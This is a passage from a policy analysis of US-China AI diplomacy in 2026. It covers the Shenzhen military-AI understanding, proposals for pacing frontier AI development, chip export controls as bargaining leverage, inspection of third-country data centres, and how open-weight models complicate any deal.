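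A week later the governments had not announced a date for the November round. There appears to be no public report that it took place, so it is unclear whether officials met. Officials from the two countries may have discussed AI privately around the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, which Bessent had said would advance the dialogue.

Trump and Xi met on November 19, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but did not explain what these were. Trump said he and Xi had talked about superintelligence without defining it.

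Bessent was more specific in a CNBC interview the next day, when he said Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. This Shenzhen understanding is broader than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the evidence for it is weaker, because the reports rely on one American official's description, whereas both governments published the Lima statement.

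Bessent's wording also varied. He first said the rule covered "any military decisions", and elsewhere that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would restrict a single armed drone, but the second probably would not. "Involved" is also vague, because it covers an officer who spends ten seconds approving a list of targets chosen by AI. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work in practice (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

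The narrower version would be easier to reconcile with US domestic policy. The Pentagon had refused to promise Anthropic that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons, and it could keep that position while still having a person approve every major operation.

Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he said American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Beijing also did not get the looser chip controls it had reportedly wanted in September. Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip Chinese companies could buy under licence, and the United States had tightened its chip restrictions shortly before the summit, according to BigGo Finance. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in Miami, for the fourth time in a year, according to Newsroom America's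 *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

### Could warnings lead to limits?

The two governments have not agreed to limit the pace of AI development. If an American company doubled its training compute next month and produced a far more capable model without an accident, neither the incident channel nor the military understanding would require the company to stop. Washington would have nothing to report through the channel, and the understanding would apply only if the armed forces let the model launch a major operation by itself.

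Some analysts think smaller agreements could lead towards a limit on the pace of frontier AI development. Asia Society expects the talks to take at least one to two years and to begin with risks that both sides already recognise, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In its most optimistic scenario, they would extend to recursive self-improvement and loss of control. Asia Society also hopes the talks will push both governments to build agencies that can evaluate frontier models and act on what they find. A limit on pace would need such agencies, though Asia Society does not predict that the talks will produce a limit. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, has said that cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but that distrust could hold it back, according to EconoTimes.

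Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, is more doubtful. She told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Other analysts told ABC News that substantial cooperation was unlikely soon, though modest steps might lead to deeper diplomatic ties. Bessent expects the talks to take up "new areas of risk management" as AI advances, but has not suggested including the pace of development.

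An incident channel could make a slowdown less likely. If the two governments thought they could contain accidents by warning each other, they might feel safer racing. But frequent alerts might frighten them into slowing down, and nobody can know which effect would be stronger until the channel is in use.

The Cold War does not clearly support the optimists, because the hotline and naval rules between the United States and the Soviet Union did not produce the nuclear limits that followed them. Those limits came out of separate talks that had already lasted for years. The two countries agreed to set up the hotline in June 1963 and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests less than two months later, but they had been negotiating about tests since 1958. In May 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement one day before their first agreements limiting nuclear arms, which they had been negotiating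 since 1969. The United States and China have announced no such talks on the pace of AI.

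## What a deal might contain

Neither government has published terms for a slowdown, so the available proposals come from academics, think tanks and company heads. They take four main approaches, and none goes as far as the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted.

| Route | What the United States gives | What China gives | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure and exchange | A slowdown, and an end to its threat to throttle Chinese AI | A slowdown | The threat of renewed throttling |
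| Small steps first | Accident reports and safety research | The same | Very little beyond regular meetings |
| Parallel restraint | Nothing that China can demand | Nothing that the United States can demand | Each country's fear of its own AI |
| A certifying body | Access to American models and markets | Acceptance of common standards | Loss of access |

### Pressure and exchange

In October 2026, Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, and Peter Salib, a law professor, argued that Washington must be ready to throttle Chinese AI, because China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They said Washington should offer to give up that throttling in exchange for mutual pacing. Beijing would then be weighing a slowdown against something worse than the present race.

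Rhodium Group, a research firm that specialises in China, estimated in its December 2026 study *Recursive Self-Denial* how much worse off Chinese companies would be if Washington withdrew the licences for Nvidia's H200 chips and strictly enforced its rules on smuggling and rented computing power. American computing power in 2027 would be 12 times what Chinese companies could use, instead of six times. If the American total stayed the same, Chinese companies would have half as much computing power as they would otherwise.

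In return for slowing down, China would avoid that loss and get American restraint. The United States could slow down without China overtaking it. Throttling is also a better punishment for cheating than a return to racing, because it mainly hurts the cheater. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, adding such a penalty cut the required chance of detection from 88% to 47%.

But a threat works only if giving in makes it stop, and Beijing has reason to doubt that it would. Washington extended its restrictions two weeks after trade talks in September 2025, and tightened them again days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026. The plan also assumes that China will not accept permanent second place. If that is true, throttling might get China to negotiate, but the deal would still have to offer it a way out of second place. A common ceiling on capability would do that, but many Americans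 who support throttling want to keep China from catching up.

### Small steps first

The Center for American Progress wrote a list of five goals for the ministers' meeting in September 2026. It wanted the two countries to:

1. set up an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns;
2. define a "genuine security threat" that would require them to pace the frontier;
3. form a working group of officials, scientists, companies and safety organisations, and announce its next meeting;
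4. declare that research on alignment and control should be public, and commit to publishing it;
5. issue a joint statement from Trump and Xi about the risk of losing control.

By the end of the month the two governments had agreed to set up an incident channel, which is roughly the first item, and to talk again in November, which is a small part of the third. They had not publicly defined a threat, and they issued separate summaries instead of a joint statement. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) had expected a similar result, with some cooperation on the worst dangers but no sweeping agreement to slow down.

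The fourth item is unusual because it could help even if only one side complied. If American laboratories published their methods for controlling AI and Chinese ones did not, Chinese models might still become safer, including the open-weight ones that American companies use. Deciding what counts as safety research would be difficult. Training models on human feedback, for example, began partly as safety research but also helped turn language models into commercial chatbots. A rule to publish all alignment research would sometimes require companies to give up a commercial advantage, so they would have an incentive to label their best work as something else.

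The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wants officials to use the dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare for verification. In the US, it wants CAISI and industry to run a consortium that would test verification hardware, offer prizes and build a fully verifiable data centre. Under IFP's definition of pacing, governments would set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated AI research, and a company that crossed one would have incentives to move staff and compute to safety work or to serving customers. IFP accepts that AI could still improve much faster than it does today, so neither country would give up much at first.

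The September agreement left the incident channel almost undefined. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren's proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a fuller version. In it, officials would agree on definitions of AI incidents, regularly share information about risks and domestic rules, set procedures for notifying each other, and review each incident afterwards. Technical staff and company representatives would join them in subgroups.

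Godek and Elmgren use the 1998 agreement on military safety at sea as their model. They say such arrangements last when they have regular meetings, a narrow scope and practical value to both sides. But the 1998 agreement is a mixed example, since unanswered calls and cancelled meetings followed it.

Small steps give the two governments information and some practice in working together without requiring either to give up much, but they may take too long. Asia Society estimates that the current talks may need at least one to two years, and OpenAI's automated research could be well advanced by then. Diplomats could agree on what counts as an incident too late for a slowdown to do the most good. The verification research best addresses this problem, because the tools take time to build and engineers can start before there is any agreement.

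### Parallel restraint without a treaty

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, doubts that binding agreements with real force are possible now. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would make its own AI safer because it considered this essential to its own security, regardless of what the other did. Officials and researchers from both countries would meet to compare threats and ways of testing for dangerous abilities.

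A method is worth sharing if it helps safety much more than capability. Sheehan's example is a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, which Americans should probably want even an adversary to adopt. The United States could offer its longer experience of technical safety research, and China its experience of registering and testing models under detailed national rules. Meetings to exchange methods would also show each side how seriously the other had thought about a risk. Without that information, leaders in each country will tend to assume that the other is racing recklessly.

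Only self-interest enforces this arrangement, which makes it easy to start but limits what it can achieve. A government might test its models thoroughly and still build them as fast as it can. Sheehan concedes that the approach may not be enough.

Amodei's version would do more to slow China, partly against its will. On December 6, 2026, he wrote that the American industry should not pause alone, but that if a verifiable global pause included China, "then yes, we should do it". He put the chances of that at "very low" but added "we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), a Reuters report. A week earlier he had rejected a general pause.

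He considers another path more realistic. Democracies would tighten their own safeguards and restrict China's access to chips, while China slowed its own AI because the technology threatened the Communist Party. He also wants a crackdown on distillation, better security at laboratories, and negotiations on military uses such as biological weapons, according to the South Korean site iNews24 (2026). Reuters reported him as saying that a global pause would gain at least an extra year or two, but iNews24 attached that figure to these lesser measures.

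A year is a lot to expect from the lesser measures. Suppose American companies would reach a dangerous level of AI in 12 months at full speed. If controls and Beijing's own caution cut China's pace by 30%, American companies could also slow by 30% without losing their lead in ability. They would then reach the dangerous level after about 17 months, a gain of only five months. To gain a full year, both countries would have to move at half speed. Halving China's computing power might not halve its pace, since Chinese laboratories have done well with less computing power.

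Export controls on chips could also make Chinese AI development less cautious. A laboratory with fewer chips may cut safety training first, and a government that believes an enemy is holding it back may be less willing to slow down voluntarily.

When reporters asked China's foreign ministry about Amodei's comments on December 8, the spokesperson Mao Ning called for "genuine multilateralism" and said governments should "promptly improve measures to prevent it from getting out of control", according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). Mao neither accepted nor rejected a pause and made no commitments on China's behalf, but the reply was milder than the ministry's response to Amodei's September essay.

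### A body that certifies countries and companies

In an article for the Financial Times in early July 2026, Altman proposed a US-led international forum that would set standards, assess what AI systems can do, and make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules" (quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes the plan as an IAEA for AI that would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply. The forum could run a slowdown if its standards included a limit on the pace of AI development.

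The IAEA began with a similar bargain, in which countries got help with civilian nuclear technology in return for accepting safeguards on its use. Such a bargain works best when suppliers agree not to undercut each other. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union, despite their rivalry, joined a group of nuclear exporters that set common conditions for sales. AI suppliers have no such agreement. A country that the forum refused to certify could download a Chinese model for free. Access to American models is an even weaker incentive for China itself, which has its own models and which Anthropic already refuses to serve.

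Access to markets might matter more. American companies use Chinese models widely, and Chinese developers would lose customers under a rule that those companies could buy only certified AI. But the rule would also raise costs for the American companies, which have already lobbied against restrictions on Chinese models.

Altman's forum may not include China. In May 2026 OpenAI supported a global body with China as a member. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reports that in June, after Altman presented his idea to the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, OpenAI's Chris Lehane described a forum for "different democratic countries". A forum of democracies could carry out the second of Amodei's three steps, but it would not be a deal with China.

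Others object to who would write the rules. Axios reports fears that the rules would entrench the leading companies, because large companies can afford complicated certification and start-ups may not be able to. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) supports the idea if governments and civil society help set the standards and someone can enforce them. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, by the computer scientist Wendy Hall and others, considers an American-led forum better than leaving each country to improvise, but argues for an international agency that a few companies or powerful states could not control.

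### Whether export controls can be traded

Every route to a deal has to address export controls. Supporters of the controls argue that if self-improving AI is dangerous enough to need limits on how fast it is developed, the United States can accept those limits only if something slows China too. Beijing treats the controls as its main evidence that American talk of safety is a cover for containment.

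Some Americans would keep chip controls out of any negotiation. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, said they "should not be up for negotiation", as quoted in The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). Sheehan reaches the same conclusion for a reason related to safety. Sheehan argues that making advanced AI safe takes sustained effort, and that a government that did it only as a concession would do it badly. If looser chip controls are all that Chinese officials want from the talks, Sheehan thinks Americans should walk away. This argument is persuasive for safety research, which depends on sincere effort, but less so for a limit on training runs, which would work whatever the motive, as long as inspectors could check compliance.

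The Trump administration has already used export controls in bargaining, though not over AI safety. In 2025 it held off on new controls, even in response to Chinese cyberespionage, because it feared upsetting a trade truce, according to CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026). That December, Trump agreed to let China buy H200 chips and, as the Carnegie Endowment pointed out, apparently got nothing in return. Beijing could reasonably conclude that it can get looser controls without slowing its AI development.

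It is also uncertain how much China would offer in exchange for chips, because Chinese companies want them but the Chinese government also wants to stop depending on American suppliers. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes a Tencent executive who called limited computing resources "the most severe problem", and reports that DeepSeek's founder said American restrictions force Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same result. Yet months after Washington lifted its ban on H200 sales in January 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick testified that nobody had completed a sale and that China's own policy was an obstacle, according to an opinion piece in The Washington Times.

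The possible concessions differ in how easily Washington could reverse them. An American cloud company could cut off rented computing power within a day, and could check its records to see how much the customer had used. Washington could not recover chips after delivery, though they would become outdated within a few years. With chipmaking machines, China could produce its own chips long after a deal collapsed. A government seeking self-reliance would probably want the machines most and the rented computing power least, so the concessions that are easiest to reverse are likely to be worth the least to Beijing.

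Rhodium Group's projections suggest what access could be worth in 2030. In one scenario, Chinese companies are allowed to rent computing power from the large American cloud companies, and in the other, Washington enforces strict controls. The table shows how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies could use. The last column assumes that the American total is the same in both scenarios.

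| China's own chip production | Strict controls | Access through US cloud companies | Effect of access on China's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows slowly | 17 times | 5 times | 3.4 times as much |
| Grows quickly | 5 times | 3 times | 1.7 times as much |

The better China becomes at making chips, the less it would give up for American ones. Its leading chipmaker, SMIC, already makes chips with features described as 7 nanometres and has reportedly made some at 5, though expensively and with many defects. Tech Policy Press' *Technology restrictions have become a central instrument of economic statecraft* argues that hopes of freezing a technology gap through export restrictions have repeatedly proved optimistic. If so, the controls lose bargaining value over time, and Washington would get the most in return by negotiating over them soon. Jensen Huang, who resigned from Nvidia in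 November 2026, argued that the controls speed up this loss by pushing China to replace American chips.

Washington cannot use the same control as both a permanent safeguard and something to trade, because it would have to promise its allies never to lift the control and promise Beijing that it might. But it could keep the ban on the most advanced machines and offer China either rented computing power or chips that stay in data centres open to inspectors. Offering the chips would also help verification, because inspectors would know where they were. Since either offer would shorten China's breakout time by giving it more computing power, Washington should make one only in return for limits that inspectors can already check.

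Amodei insists on keeping the controls, which rules this out. Keeping them protects the American lead but leaves Washington with little to offer that Beijing has asked for.

### Who else would have to take part

Companies in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan make essential chips, memory or machines. Washington could not promise China a Dutch lithography machine without the Dutch government's agreement. These countries have also given up sales to support American controls. If they expect Washington to trade the controls away for Chinese concessions to the United States, they have less reason to keep losing money.

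A chip registry would need TSMC's factory records from Taiwan. Beijing claims Taiwan as part of China and would not sign a treaty that treated it as a state. The IAEA has inspected Taiwan's nuclear facilities for decades even though Taiwan is not a member. TSMC could similarly give its records to an inspection body without Taiwan signing anything alongside China.

If a deal limited training only on American and Chinese soil, companies from either country could evade it by training elsewhere. Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Rhodium Group reports that a new American rule ended this and required licences for sales to five countries, mostly in Southeast Asia, from which chips were likely to reach China. Under such a deal, American companies could move training to a campus planned for Abu Dhabi with American partners, which is meant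 to draw five gigawatts. By the earlier figures, that is enough for about twelve simultaneous training runs of 10^27 FLOP.

Washington has influence over these hosts because they want American chips. The Biden administration wrote a rule that sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips. The Trump administration scrapped it in May 2025, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended keeping some form of tiers and using chips as leverage. For example, a host could get more chips if it admitted inspectors from both the US and China. China would want a say in choosing the inspectors.

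Open-weight models present a different problem, because nobody can recall them once they are released. Even if China and the United States stopped all new training tomorrow, anyone could still improve the last open model. Further training at the 10^23 FLOP limit in the MIRI draft would take about 29 H100s for 100 days, and those would fit in four servers. A slowdown would therefore need a rule on releases before open models reached the dangerous level, and the rule would have to cover developers in other countries, such as Mistral in France.

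The United States currently has no such rule, and its secret review system exempts Chinese open-weight models, according to the Center for American Progress. A joint rule would therefore place new requirements on Washington as well as Beijing. China would probably give up more, because it has committed more to open models. It might accept a rule that covered only models that testing showed to be above a set level of danger, such as giving serious help with biological weapons, since most of its releases would be unaffected.

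### Two countries or many

A deal could be limited to the United States and China, which have nearly all the frontier developers. Two governments can agree on a definition more easily than the 193 that attended the UN's AI dialogue in Geneva in July, and fewer people would see the sensitive information they share. But the Center for American Progress wants the United States to consult its allies before it seriously considers joint testing or regulation with China, and a deal made without the chipmaking countries might be impossible to carry out.

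The two governments also publicly favour different formats. Mao called for a framework based on "broad consensus", while Trump rejects any "globalist scheme". China has more supporters in a large forum, whereas a small one gives the United States more to bargain with. The two have still talked to each other directly, so Beijing's preference for a global framework may be less firm than it sounds.

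The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty combined the two formats. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in August 1967 and opened the treaty to other countries the following year. Most eventually joined, but China and France, which already had nuclear weapons, stayed out until 1992. Chinese officials long complained that the treaty protected the superpowers' monopoly. If China and the United States drafted an AI deal this way, other countries could make the same complaint about it.

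Countries that stayed out of an AI deal would matter less at first, because they could not easily get enough chips to reach the frontier. That would change as better algorithms reduced the number of chips needed. At the rate of improvement given earlier, a model that takes a very large data centre to train today would, three years from now, take about 4% as many chips. Many countries could afford that, so the United States and China would have about three years to bring them into the deal.
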